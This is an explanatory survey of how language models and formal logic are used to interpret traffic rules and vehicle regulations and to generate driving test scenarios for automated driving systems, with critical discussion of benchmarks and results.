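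To tag the legal provisions, the program gives Qwen3-8B a yes-or-no question about every pair of provision and tag. Each question includes a learned prompt for that tag, called an anchor, which consists of 20 numerical vectors that the model processes like words, although they don't correspond to readable text. Training adjusts the anchors and leaves the model unchanged. When all tags shared one anchor, only 16% of the assigned tags were right, compared with 76% when each tag had its own.

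A provision applies if the scenario has all of the provision's tags. The program also gives the scenario the parent of each tag, so for a T-junction it retrieves provisions about T-junctions and about junctions in general. It does not retrieve a provision that also has a traffic-light tag if the scenario has no traffic light. The model then sorts the retrieved provisions into mandatory and prohibitive requirements, using cues such as "should" and "not allowed".

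Jian and colleagues tested this on OnSite, a Chinese dataset of 5,897 scenarios from videos of risky driving and from roadside cameras. They split the scenarios wherever the features of the road or situation changed, which produced 104,608 segments. These segments had only 896 distinct combinations of tags, and the researchers wrote the correct requirements for each combination by hand.

The table shows their results as F1 scores, which combine the share of given answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that were found. A perfect score is 1.

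| Task | Tested on | Best other method | Jian and colleagues | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to tags | 310 provisions | 0.513 | 0.804 | 29.1 | 57% |
| Mandatory requirements | 896 tag combinations | 0.364 | 0.733 | 36.9 | 101% |
| Prohibitive requirements | 896 tag combinations | 0.390 | 0.772 | 38.2 | 98% |

All three reported gains are differences in percentage points, although the paper calls two of them, 36.9% and 38.2%, relative. The 29.1-point gain for matching was measured on the provisions, not on the 5,897 scenarios. The scores for requirements measure how many words the output shares with the hand-written version, so a wrong speed in an otherwise correct sentence would lower the score only slightly.

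The pipeline finds applicable rules but has no step for ranking them. In the ambulance example, it could retrieve and list both the ban on crossing and the duty to give way. It also has no category for permissions, though many exceptions are permissions. Jian and colleagues write that future systems need more flexible ways to handle justified deviations.

The pipeline also monitored 20 driving systems at a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

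### Several rules at once, in several countries

Which rule applies also depends on location. Turning right on red is often legal in the United States but illegal in Singapore. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) search only the documents that apply in a given city, then use a language model to judge whether each possible action is lawful. They tested the system in Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. The hard cases they wrote involve local rules or at least three rules at once. In these cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) judged legality correctly for 86% of actions from memory and for 95% with the retrieved rules. The full system, which also separates binding rules from safety advice, reached 99%.

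*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores when rules conflict. The benchmark has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on traffic rules from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. To build the questions, the researchers have a language model label each rule by the action it governs, by whether it requires, forbids or permits that action, and by whether it is static, like a road sign, or dynamic, like a duty to another road user. A program then pairs rules about the same action, and a model removes pairs that couldn't apply at the same time. Two speed limits conflict if no speed satisfies both.

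The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5 pro, the best of the 14 models at every level, when given four images of each situation. Guessing would give 25%.

| Level | Rules in the question | One rule | Two rules | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single rule | 87% | – | – |
| 2 | Static rules | – | 84% | 61% |
| 3 | Dynamic rules | – | 72% | 59% |
| 4 | Static and dynamic rules | – | 70% | 55% |
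| 5 | Conflicting rules | – | 44% | 35% |

Poor image recognition explains little of the drop at level 5, because GPT-5 pro still got only 47% right on conflicts between two rules when given a written description instead of images. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample from each level. GPT-5 pro dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The gap between 99% and 44% is partly due to differences in the questions. Cai and colleagues supplied the relevant rules, and several rules can apply at once without contradicting one another. Ma and colleagues gave no rules in the main test, and their prompt for writing conflict questions specifies borderline conditions and correct answers that are "counterintuitive but reasonable".

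DriveCombo also counts two rules as conflicting only when one requires what the other forbids. A ban on crossing a solid line and permission to cross it to pass an obstruction therefore count as compatible, so the level 5 score doesn't measure how well models handle that kind of exception.

Ma and colleagues use a fixed order to choose the correct answer when rules conflict. Pedestrian safety comes first, followed by emergency vehicles, officers directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. An ambulance therefore outranks a red light, as in the German example. "Emergency exceptions" come last, below road markings. Read literally, this order means an emergency would never justify crossing a solid line.

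Ma and colleagues keep each country's rules separate and name the country in every question. On questions about conflicting rules, the six commercial models averaged 43% for the United States and 37% for Japan. But the researchers cite two Chinese laws to support their priority order, and they use the same pipeline to build the questions for all five countries. A model could therefore lose marks on a Japanese or British question for following local priorities that differ from that order.

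## Building driving scenarios from rules

Once engineers know which rule applies, they still need a driving scenario to test it. Testing a rule about giving way at a junction requires a junction, a second car on the main road, and a route that brings the ego vehicle to the junction while the other car is close. Engineers used to build such scenarios by hand. Since 2023, several research teams have used language models to draft them from the text of the rule.

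### Scenario languages

Simulators can read scenarios written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language made for one purpose. OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard based on XML, requires exact values for many details, including the coordinates and orientation of each vehicle. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a scenario in which one car cuts into another's lane takes about 260 lines in such a language.

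Scenic is a programming language in which a tester can write a range or a probability distribution instead of a single value. For example, `ahead of ego by Range(40, 120)` places a vehicle between 40 and 120 metres in front of the ego vehicle, and each run of the program picks a new distance. One program therefore describes many concrete scenarios.

Language models asked to write scenario code directly often produce syntax errors or contradictory scenes, as Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) note in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*. Many pipelines therefore have the model fill in a short form, which a conventional program turns into code.

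*Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to produce OpenSCENARIO files. The model chooses elements from a catalogue with six layers: the road, fixtures such as signs, temporary changes such as traffic cones, other road users, weather and time of day, and the ego vehicle. The team generated 368 scenarios for the Carla simulator and counted 533 safety violations in them. But the input is a tester's description of the situation, so a person still has to work out what situation a traffic rule calls for.

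### From a handbook sentence to a running test

TARGET, the system that Deng and colleagues built around GPT-4, starts from the rule itself. For example, one sentence in the Texas Driver Handbook requires a driver whose street ends at a through street to stop and yield to vehicles on the through street. TARGET has its own scenario language with four components, and the table fills them in for this rule with illustrative values.

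| Component | Content for this rule | What the program makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sunny, daytime | Weather and time settings |
| Road network | T-junction | A matching place on the map |
| Actors | Ego vehicle: car, turning left, behind the junction. Other vehicle: car, going forward, left of the junction | A start point and destination for each |
| Oracle | Stop, yield | Functions that check the recorded run |

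The form contains no coordinates. It requires a weather condition and a time of day, which the model has to choose because the handbook sentence mentions neither.

GPT-4 fills in the form in three steps. First, it writes a draft from a prompt that contains the grammar of the language, lists of its usual terms, one worked example and the rule. It then checks whether the draft is consistent with the rule and corrects it if necessary. Finally, it replaces each term with the closest one on the list, so that "go straight" becomes "go forward". If nothing on the list is close, it keeps its own term, which lets the system accept a traffic sign that isn't listed. After all three steps, every element of the form matched the researchers' own version for 90 of the 98 rules they tried.

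TARGET needs the third step because the rest of it is conventional software that looks up the terms. "Foggy", for example, becomes a fog density of 0.5 in Carla. Like the thresholds in expert formulas, this number comes from the engineers, not the handbook.

The program searches the map for a place to set the scenario. It divides every road into short routes along the lanes and records what each route contains, such as a junction, a solid line or a stop sign. It keeps the routes that match the road network in the form and picks one that fits the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, here a left turn at a T-junction. It then searches nearby for a route that suits the other car. If it can't find one, it tries the next candidate for the ego vehicle. If every candidate fails, it reports that the map has no suitable place for the scenario.

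The ego vehicle starts one route earlier so that the ADS can reach a steady speed before the junction. The other car drives from the start of its route to the end. Deng and colleagues describe how the search places the two cars, but they don't describe any step that coordinates their arrival times. If the other car has already passed when the ego vehicle reaches the junction, the ego vehicle has nobody to yield to, and the run tests only whether it stops.

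During the run, a monitor logs positions, speeds and steering angles in every frame. TARGET has one hand-written function for each term that can appear in the oracle. The function for "keep lane", for instance, uses the logged positions to check that the car has not moved into another lane. As with LawSentry's library, several rules can share one function, so a mistake in the function affects every rule that uses it.

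The monitor also reports collisions and any run in which the car fails to reach its destination within 60 seconds. Of the four driving systems in the 2023 experiment, LAV had the fewest rule violations (69) and collisions (2) but the most timeouts (70), because it often stopped at junctions with nobody in front of it. A car that waits forever satisfies a duty to yield, so the rule oracles alone would have made LAV look like the best driver.

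### What was lost on the way

In the 2023 preprint, Deng and colleagues took their rules from the six handbook chapters on safe driving. They left out rules that came with figures, covered situations such as parking, or applied to people outside vehicles. The table shows what happened to the remaining 98 rules at each stage of the pipeline.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules in the benchmark | 98 |
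| Rules the simulator could support | 54 |
| Possible combinations of these rules with eight maps | 432 |
| Scenarios generated | 217 |
| Scenarios that ran normally (90%) | About 195 |

The simulator caused the largest loss of rules. Carla's original maps have few traffic signs, and before the researchers added signs and railway tracks, the simulator supported fewer than half as many rules. Even with the additions, 44 rules had no scenario. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with LawBreaker in a different simulator, and a stronger language model wouldn't have helped in either case.

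On average, each rule fitted only about four of the eight maps, because the maps contain different signs and road markings. Of the 217 scenarios, 7% failed to compile and 3% crashed while running. The researchers traced most of these failures to the Carla simulator, which sometimes gave vehicles starting coordinates below the road surface.

The four driving systems produced 387 rule violations, 198 collisions and 165 timeouts in the scenarios. These add up to 750, although the preprint's abstract gives approximately 700. The journal version, by Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), reports 610 problems in 284 scenarios, with seven driving systems, three simulators and, as before, 54 rules. Because the experiments differ, the lower total doesn't mean that the driving systems improved.

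The researchers excluded rules with figures because general-purpose language models couldn't process images in 2023, but this exclusion is no longer necessary. Tu and Zhang (2025), who also worked on TARGET, have since built TrafficComposer, which generates scenarios from a text description and an image of the traffic scene. These scenarios can serve as tests or as starting points for a search.

### Seventy-five videos and a class of students

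A scenario can run without errors and still misrepresent the rule it was built from. To check for this, Deng and colleagues randomly selected 18 of the 54 rules for the 2023 preprint, which gave them 75 scenarios. Software engineering students watched a video of each scenario alongside the rule's text and rated the match on a five-point scale from "totally match" to "totally not match". The researchers divided the videos among five surveys with 10 to 35 participants each.

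Most votes went to the top two ratings. The students judged that 23 videos fully matched their rules and that 50, apparently including those 23, matched at least partially. None of the 50 received a vote in the bottom two categories, which suggests that each of the other 25 videos received at least one such vote. The students largely agreed with one another, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

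The low-rated scenarios had two causes, both in the simulator. On some maps, a "wet" road looked as if it only had shadows on it. Carla's map data also labels most broken lines as solid. This mislabeling is worse for a test, because the map search may place a rule about solid lines at a broken one. If the oracle then counts crossing that line as a violation, it raises a false alarm when the car crosses.

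The videos show the scenario but not the test oracle. A student can see that another car approaches from the left, but not how the yield function decides whether the ego vehicle gave way. The ratings therefore cover only the scenario. Software engineering students may also not notice when a scene leaves out a legal condition.

### Asking for the violation instead

TARGET sets up a situation and observes how the ADS responds. SLaFE, presented in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead starts from a traffic violation and searches for a situation in which the ADS commits it.

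The prompt casts the language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a "Driving Violation Analyst" and asks it to describe the exact moment at which a driver breaks the rule. The answer lists the road users and objects involved, their states, and the forbidden action. A second set of prompts reduces this description to five fields. For a rule that forbids driving over a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it, they might look like this:

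| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intention of the ego vehicle | Pass the intersection |
| Location of the violation | Crosswalk |
| Required state of others | A pedestrian is walking |
| Position | The ego vehicle is on the crosswalk |
| Required map element | A crosswalk |

A program uses the fields to build a starting scenario. It chooses a route that leads over a crosswalk, sets the traffic lights to their normal cycle and adds a walking pedestrian. It also marks out a violation zone, the area the car must not enter under these conditions. After each run, it scores the scenario:

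score = |R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|

R_D is the area the car can reach from its current position and speed, and R_T is the violation zone. If R_D is 200 m² and 50 m² of it lies in R_T, the score is 0.25. The program then changes the scenario to raise the score. It may add a vehicle that blocks 100 m² of reachable lawful space, which doubles the score to 0.5, or change the speed of a vehicle blocking the way into the zone.

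SLaFE also shares scenarios between rules. Running a red light and running a yellow light involve the same stretch of road, so a promising scenario for one may work for the other. It groups similar rules and, after each run, checks whether the scenario would also be useful for the group's other rules.

Liu and colleagues tested SLaFE on ten rules from Chinese and US law, with Baidu's Apollo 7.0 as the driving system. SLaFE triggered violations of all ten. VioHawk, the best earlier tool, triggered violations of nine. The other tools reached three at most, including LawBreaker with two and the tool in *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023) with three. Ten rules is a small selection, since the 2023 paper reports 81 violation situations in the testable articles of Chinese traffic law alone.

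SLaFE took an average of 5.1 minutes per violation, and VioHawk took 9.0. SLaFE works on all ten rules together, and Liu and colleagues time each of its violations from the previous one, so its times for individual rules are not very informative. The totals are easier to compare, with SLaFE needing about 51 minutes for ten violations and VioHawk about 81 minutes for nine.

This lead seems to come from the sharing between rules, not from the language model. When Liu and colleagues switched off the sharing, SLaFE triggered nine violations and took 8.6 minutes on average, almost the same as VioHawk. But VioHawk relies on starting scenarios designed by hand, so the language model replaced that work without slowing the search.

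A violation in SLaFE is also not always the driving system's fault. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the violation zone covers everywhere the car can reach, which leaves the car no lawful place to go. Liu and colleagues describe no check that a lawful way out remains. Their yellow-light rule, like LawBreaker's formula, can also forbid a car to continue when it is too close to the line to stop, and a search for violations may well find such a case. The ten out of ten result is therefore good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that Apollo has ten faults.

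### What reviewers thought of the translated rules

Liu and colleagues asked ten people from computer science to rate the model's descriptions of the violations on a five-point scale. The group included two professors who specialise in system testing and four graduate students with more than two years of research on autonomous driving. The raters gave high scores to the part of the descriptions that states the violation. A few found some of the wording ambiguous, usually because the law itself was vague.

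Their ratings were lower for the road users and objects in the scene, especially for their states. Many laws don't specify these details, so the model filled them in from context and sometimes added irrelevant objects or wrong states. The program builds the scene from the description, so an extra parked car can change what the ego vehicle can do.

Two of the researchers worked out the correct values for the five fields and compared the model's answers with them. They also tried different ways of prompting.

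| Method | Rules translated correctly, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Straight from the law to the five fields, one prompt | 7 |
| Description and fields in the same prompt | 1 |
| Description first, then all fields in a second prompt | 3 |
| Description first, then a separate prompt for each field | 10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that it helps to describe the scene before filling in the fields. Their results support this only when each field has its own prompt. With fewer prompts, describing the scene first made the translation much worse. They did not try separate prompts without a description, so the improvement may come from asking one question at a time.

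### Changing the scene and comparing the behaviour

Both TARGET and SLaFE need a condition that determines whether a single run is lawful. Metamorphic testing compares two runs instead. The tester changes something in the scene and checks whether the system's behaviour changes as expected, without having to specify the correct speed for either run.

AutoMT, which Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *AUTOMT*, derives such expectations from traffic rules. Each has three parts: a type of road, a change to the scene, and the expected response. The rule about stopping at a steady red light becomes:

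```
Given  the ego vehicle approaches an intersection
When   a red light is added
Then   the ego vehicle should slow down
```

Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each propose a version, and GPT-4o helps select one by answering yes-or-no questions about whether each version fits the rule. The software then looks for a suitable recording of real driving, edits the red light into the image and generates a short video from it. It runs the driving system on both the original and the edited video. The test doesn't use a simulator, and the driving system predicts a speed and a steering angle but doesn't control the car in the video.

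Liang and colleagues translated 38 German and 72 Californian rules. Three experts in metamorphic testing agreed or strongly agreed that the translation fitted the rule in 93.3% of their ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California.

One translation that an expert rejected shows that the format can lose a condition of the original rule. The German rule forbids driving faster than the limit on a sign. AutoMT turned it into the expectation that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already travelling at 40. Liang and colleagues reply that the software later selects only recordings in which the car is above the limit. That makes the test valid, but the condition appears only in the selection step, so anyone who reads only the translated rule will miss it.

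AutoMT translates the red-light rule too loosely. The law requires a stop, but AutoMT's test only requires the car to slow down, so a car that brakes a little and drives through the light can pass the test. In the evaluation, AutoMT accepted a system's reduced speed for a red light, but the human judges objected that the car should have stopped. The required slowdown depends on how much the predictions of the six tested systems vary, so the threshold comes partly from the systems under test.

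Image editing limits AutoMT the way maps limit TARGET. Only 41% of the edited tests for Germany and 48% of those for California passed the automatic validity checks. The rest failed mostly because the requested change didn't appear properly in the picture. The six driving systems failed to respond as expected in 9% to 28% of the valid tests.

To find out whether these failures mattered, Liang and colleagues showed 118 of the tests to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers agreed with AutoMT's verdict in 66% of cases. When AutoMT reported a violation, the drivers considered the behaviour unreasonable about two-thirds of the time. The drivers disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of only 0.25. For example, AutoMT required a car to slow down when snow appeared, but some drivers considered the original speed safe.

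### Crash reports instead of rules

A crash report contains much of what a rule leaves out, such as the shape of the road, the weather and where each vehicle was heading. In February 2026, Safa and colleagues adapted TARGET to read such reports. GPT-4o mini receives the report's written summary and crash sketch, along with the relevant California traffic rules, and fills in a form similar to TARGET's. The oracle specifies the section of the California Vehicle Code that a driver broke. The cases come from an NHTSA database of 2,538 crashes.

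Unlike TARGET's form, this one allows "not mentioned" for the weather, the time of day and several other details, so the model doesn't have to invent them. The next program fills the gaps with fixed defaults. An unknown speed becomes 10 m/s. If the report doesn't give the vehicles' relative direction of travel, the program has them drive towards each other, because Safa and colleagues consider this the most dangerous arrangement. An engineer can look up these defaults and change them, which is harder with a detail that a language model has made up.

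The program inserts the values into a Scenic template for one of four road layouts: straight, curve, intersection or T-intersection. The template also selects one of Carla's maps based on the layout and, for straight roads, the number of lanes, so the system doesn't have to search for a location as TARGET does. It replaces some fixed values with ranges, such as changing a speed of 10 m/s to 8 to 12 m/s. The researchers generated 2,000 variations of each scenario.

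They compared the model's forms with versions they wrote by hand for 50 crashes and found 99% of the components correct. The model made no mistakes on the environment or the road. Its few errors were in the vehicles' movements, where arrows in the sketches were ambiguous, and in identifying which rules were broken, where the legal language was hard to make precise. The 99% counts components, so the share of crash reports without any error may be lower. It also measures how well the model reads an account of one event, which is easier than working out what event would test a general rule.

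Two assessors then compared 20 of the generated scenarios with the original crashes. For one of the straight-road layouts and one of the intersections, more than 80% of their ratings were "match", the highest of four categories. For T-intersections, nearly 90% were "match" or "mostly match".

Safa and colleagues ran the scenarios with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and report that the scenarios consistently triggered the intended violations, such as crossing into the opposite lane or running a red light. Such consistency can also be a sign that a scenario forces the outcome. In one T-intersection case, the original driver's brakes had failed, and the reconstruction forced the car into the junction to produce the reported crash. A run like that reproduces the crash faithfully but can't show whether Autoware would have stopped with working brakes.

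## Safety requirements from regulations and engineering documents

While traffic rules govern how a driver behaves, vehicle regulations set out what a manufacturer must build and what it must prove before an authority approves the vehicle. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), for example, covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h and can hand control back to the driver. The subject of most of its requirements is "the system", not "the driver".

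Because the regulation is written for engineers, it defines some terms that a traffic code leaves undefined. A lane change manoeuvre starts when the outer edge of the front tyre crosses the outer edge of the lane marking, so a tester can ground that predicate without choosing a definition. A collision risk is "imminent" if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision.

Other requirements concern what happens inside the car. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as bringing the car to a stop. In temporal logic, this is roughly

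G(demand_starts → F[0,T](driver_in_control ∨ risk_manoeuvre))

where T is the time allowed for the handover. Positions and speeds are not enough to check this formula. The trace must also include the system's internal signals, and the scenario needs a simulated driver who ignores the demand.

Some requirements concern what a system is able to do. For example, a June 2025 supplement listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. A single run cannot establish that ability, because it includes only the vehicles that happened to approach.

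### A following distance, from paragraph to test

Paragraph 5.2.3.3 of Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum following distance. The original version, which Lexploria reproduces, calculates it as

d_min = v · t_front

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and t_front is a time gap that depends on the speed. That version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, where the time gap is 1.6 seconds and the minimum distance is therefore 26.7 metres. At 40 km/h, the time gap is 1.4 seconds and the distance 15.6 metres. Unlike the German duty to be able to "pull up safely", this is already an inequality that a program can check.

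The exception is harder to translate. If another road user makes the gap too small, for instance by cutting in or braking, the system must restore it "at the next available opportunity without any harsh braking", unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. A scenario can test this by having another car cut in front of the ego vehicle. The table shows which values come from the paragraph and the regulation's definitions, and which the tester has to choose; the tester's values are illustrative.

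| Quantity | In the text | Left to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | Up to 60 km/h | 30–60 km/h |
| Speed of the car cutting in | – | 30–60 km/h |
| Gap when it enters the lane | – | 5–25 m |
| Minimum distance | v · t_front | The points on the two cars between which to measure |
| Time to restore the distance | "Next available opportunity" | 6 s |
| Harsh braking | No number | More than 2 m/s² |
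| Emergency | Braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid a collision | How the other car moves in the meantime |

The regulation's annexes contain guidance on critical scenarios and track tests, which can help the tester choose the ranges. With the values in the table, the STL oracle has two parts:

G(moving ∧ car_ahead ∧ ¬O[0,6] disturbed → gap − v · t_front ≥ 0)

G(O[0,6] disturbed ∧ ¬emergency → braking ≤ 2)

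The predicate "disturbed" is true while another car is cutting in or the car ahead is braking. The upper formula requires the car to keep the minimum distance once six seconds have passed without a disturbance. The lower one forbids harsh braking until then, except in an emergency.

The tester's choices affect one another. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car at a steady 50 km/h cuts in 15 metres ahead. If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at a constant 2 m/s², it restores the minimum distance in about 2.9 seconds; at 1 m/s², it takes about 5.7 seconds. The motorway rules by Maierhofer and colleagues allow three seconds to restore the gap and treat braking above 2 m/s² as abrupt. A tester who used both limits would pass only cars that brake at between about 1.9 and 2 m/s² from the start, which the regulation does not require.

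The lower formula also has a serious fault, because the ego vehicle can violate it by braking to prevent a crash. Suppose the other car is travelling at only 30 km/h and cuts in 10 metres ahead. The ego vehicle must then brake at about 3.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Since this is less than 5 m/s², the situation doesn't count as an emergency, and the braking violates the formula. The tester can fix this by applying the limit on harsh braking only while braking at 2 m/s² would still avoid a collision.

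The upper formula has a loophole. If the car ahead touches its brakes every few seconds, "disturbed" keeps becoming true and the ego vehicle never has to restore the distance. The tester therefore also needs a threshold for how hard the car ahead must brake before the braking counts as a disturbance.

People who worked with the original regulation also found parts of it unclear. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists a proposal to clarify this paragraph, as well as the definition of an imminent collision and the term "anticipated TTC" (time to collision) in the paragraph on cut-ins. Alms and colleagues have since turned the regulation's following distance and its scenarios for cut-ins, cut-outs and braking into equations for traffic simulation. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane, exposing the vehicle that was in front of it.

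Regulation No. 157 includes a requirement that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which cannot be reduced to a threshold. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two driver models for deciding which collisions are preventable in three types of motorway event. The oracle therefore has to include a driver model. If the model avoids the collision in a given scenario, the ADS must avoid it too.

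### What current regulations require on traffic law

Regulations for automated driving also refer to traffic law, usually in a single sentence. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to comply with the traffic rules for driving in the country where it operates, and to respond to emergency vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles in a predefined area, and contains almost the same sentence. It also requires the system to respect speed limits, keep appropriate distances, signal its manoeuvres and interact safely with police and road workers.

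Neither regulation lists the traffic rules, so the manufacturer has to find and interpret them for each country. The EU regulation also requires the manufacturer to document how it verified compliance with traffic rules and how it selected its scenarios. Member States keep the right to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic.

The EU regulation sets a few priorities of the kind that Censi and colleagues wanted regulators to decide. Protecting human life comes first, and the ADS may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside it.

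*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added more specific tests in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In one test, another vehicle passes just as the car would start to leave its parking space. In another, a vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the car. This timing ensures that the car has someone to give way to. The regulation leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority, which has to decide, for example, whether a car has given way if it makes the other driver slow down slightly.

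The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved global rules for driverless vehicles in general on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, but they are not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations have six months to object to the draft, UN Regulation No. 185. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

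The World Forum also developed a parallel text for a separate treaty to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of that text into its own rules, but can decline if it gives a reason. The text relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It doesn't prescribe a single performance threshold, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers will therefore have to set more of the thresholds themselves than under Regulation No. 157.

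In April 2026, the UK proposed rewording the guidance on the new rules to make clear that one requirement permits normal interactions with traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal's examples were joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn, all of which can make other drivers adjust their speed. A formula that forbade the ADS from ever making other drivers slow down would wrongly fail a car that stopped at a red light.

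Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a vehicle as travelling legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. A tester therefore has to estimate how often violations occur, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable, whereas under the EU wording a single violation is a breach. In the United States, NHTSA was still at the outline stage in October 2026. Its list of possible chapters, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, includes one on complying with the laws of several jurisdictions.

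### Templates that fix the form of a requirement

Manufacturers turn regulations like these into hundreds of internal requirements. Writing those requirements with a template can make them easier to translate into tests later. Engineers at Rolls-Royce introduced one such template, EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), in 2009. It has five basic sentence patterns, which differ in their opening keyword.

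| Keyword | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always applies | The system shall keep the vehicle in its lane. |
| While | Applies during a state | While the vehicle is moving, the system shall keep the minimum distance. |
| When | Responds to an event | When another car cuts in, the system shall restore the minimum distance within 6 seconds. |
| If … then | Responds to something unwanted | If the driver ignores a transition demand, then the system shall perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. |
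| Where | Applies to an optional feature | Where the vehicle can change lanes, the system shall signal before each lane change. |

An EARS sentence separates the condition from the duty, but it is still ordinary English, and someone has to translate it. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) does the translation itself. Its users write in a restricted language with fixed fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the response:

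```
when cut_in system shall within 6 seconds satisfy distance_ok
```

FRET turns this into roughly the formula G(cut_in_starts → F[0,6] distance_ok). The same combination of fields always produces the same kind of formula, so the translation involves no interpretation.

The author interprets the rule earlier, when filling in the fields. "At the next available opportunity" doesn't match any of FRET's timing options, so the author has to pick a number. If the author leaves the timing blank, FRET defaults to "eventually", and a car that restores the distance ten minutes later passes. A mechanical translation can also accurately render a sentence that misstates the rule. The formula above accepts a car that complies only for an instant, as did the loose version of the speed rule that gave a car three seconds to slow down after a sign.

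Language models can also fill in templates. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems in which a model writes a structured intermediate form and conventional software converts it into logic. Those systems start from individual requirements, but many engineering documents mix requirements with other text.

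### Finding the requirements in a document

Tagliaferro and colleagues built a pipeline that turns requirements written in prose into queries for UPPAAL, a program that can estimate the probability that an event happens within a time limit. They call the pipeline agentic because it coordinates several language-model roles and a verification tool. In the extraction stage, a language model lists the individual requirements in a document. A filtering stage removes those that the formal model of the system cannot express, such as qualitative design goals. In the translation stage, a language model converts the rest into UPPAAL queries.

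They tested the pipeline with Gemini 3.1 Pro on descriptions of three robots that work with people. One delivers coffee, one transports objects and one works in a factory, so the tests did not cover driving. They also gave each stage correct requirements and queries, expert-written by hand, so that mistakes in one stage couldn't affect the next.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Missed 28 of the 71 expert requirements |
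| Filtering | Classified 63 of the 71 requirements correctly |
| Translation | 69 of 72 queries compiled; 56 counted as correct |

Of the 56 correct queries, 25 matched the expert version exactly, and a language model acting as judge accepted the other 31 as equivalent. The paper's resulting headline accuracy of 77.8% applies only to translation from perfect input. The extraction stage found 61% of the requirements, and the filter kept 94% of the usable ones. Multiplying these two rates by the translation accuracy gives about 44%. This estimate is crude because one requirement can need several queries, but it suggests that the complete pipeline would lose more than half of what an expert would have written.

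The model's extraction errors would matter in a vehicle regulation. It captured the main sequence of tasks but often left out preconditions and failure detection, and in the object transport scenario it missed battery charge and human fatigue. In Regulation No. 157, the equivalent error would be extracting the duty to keep a distance but missing what must happen when the driver ignores a transition demand. The model also added plausible requirements that were not in the text, including a safe following distance for a robot.

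*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes a different system, which translates a driving task into linear temporal logic (LTL) and then checks automatically that every behaviour the formula accepts also satisfies a set of safety rules. The paper reports no safety violations in the formulas the system produces. But the safety rules must already be written as formulas, so the guarantee depends on how faithfully they were translated. For example, the rule in the paper's traffic example ends in G(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination), which requires the car to be arriving at its destination at every moment whenever the rule applies.

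### Six models and the US pre-crash types

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies current language models to driving. It starts from NHTSA's list of 37 pre-crash types, which describe what the vehicles were doing just before a crash. A language model drafts an STL specification from a description such as "the vehicle ahead brakes". A program then changes an existing traffic scene as little as possible until it satisfies the specification.

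In each scene, one road user is the attacker, which creates the danger, and the ego vehicle has to respond. The researchers' own specification for a braking car contains roughly this condition for the attacker:

F[0.8,2] G[0,1](acceleration < −3.5) ∧ F[2.4,5] contact

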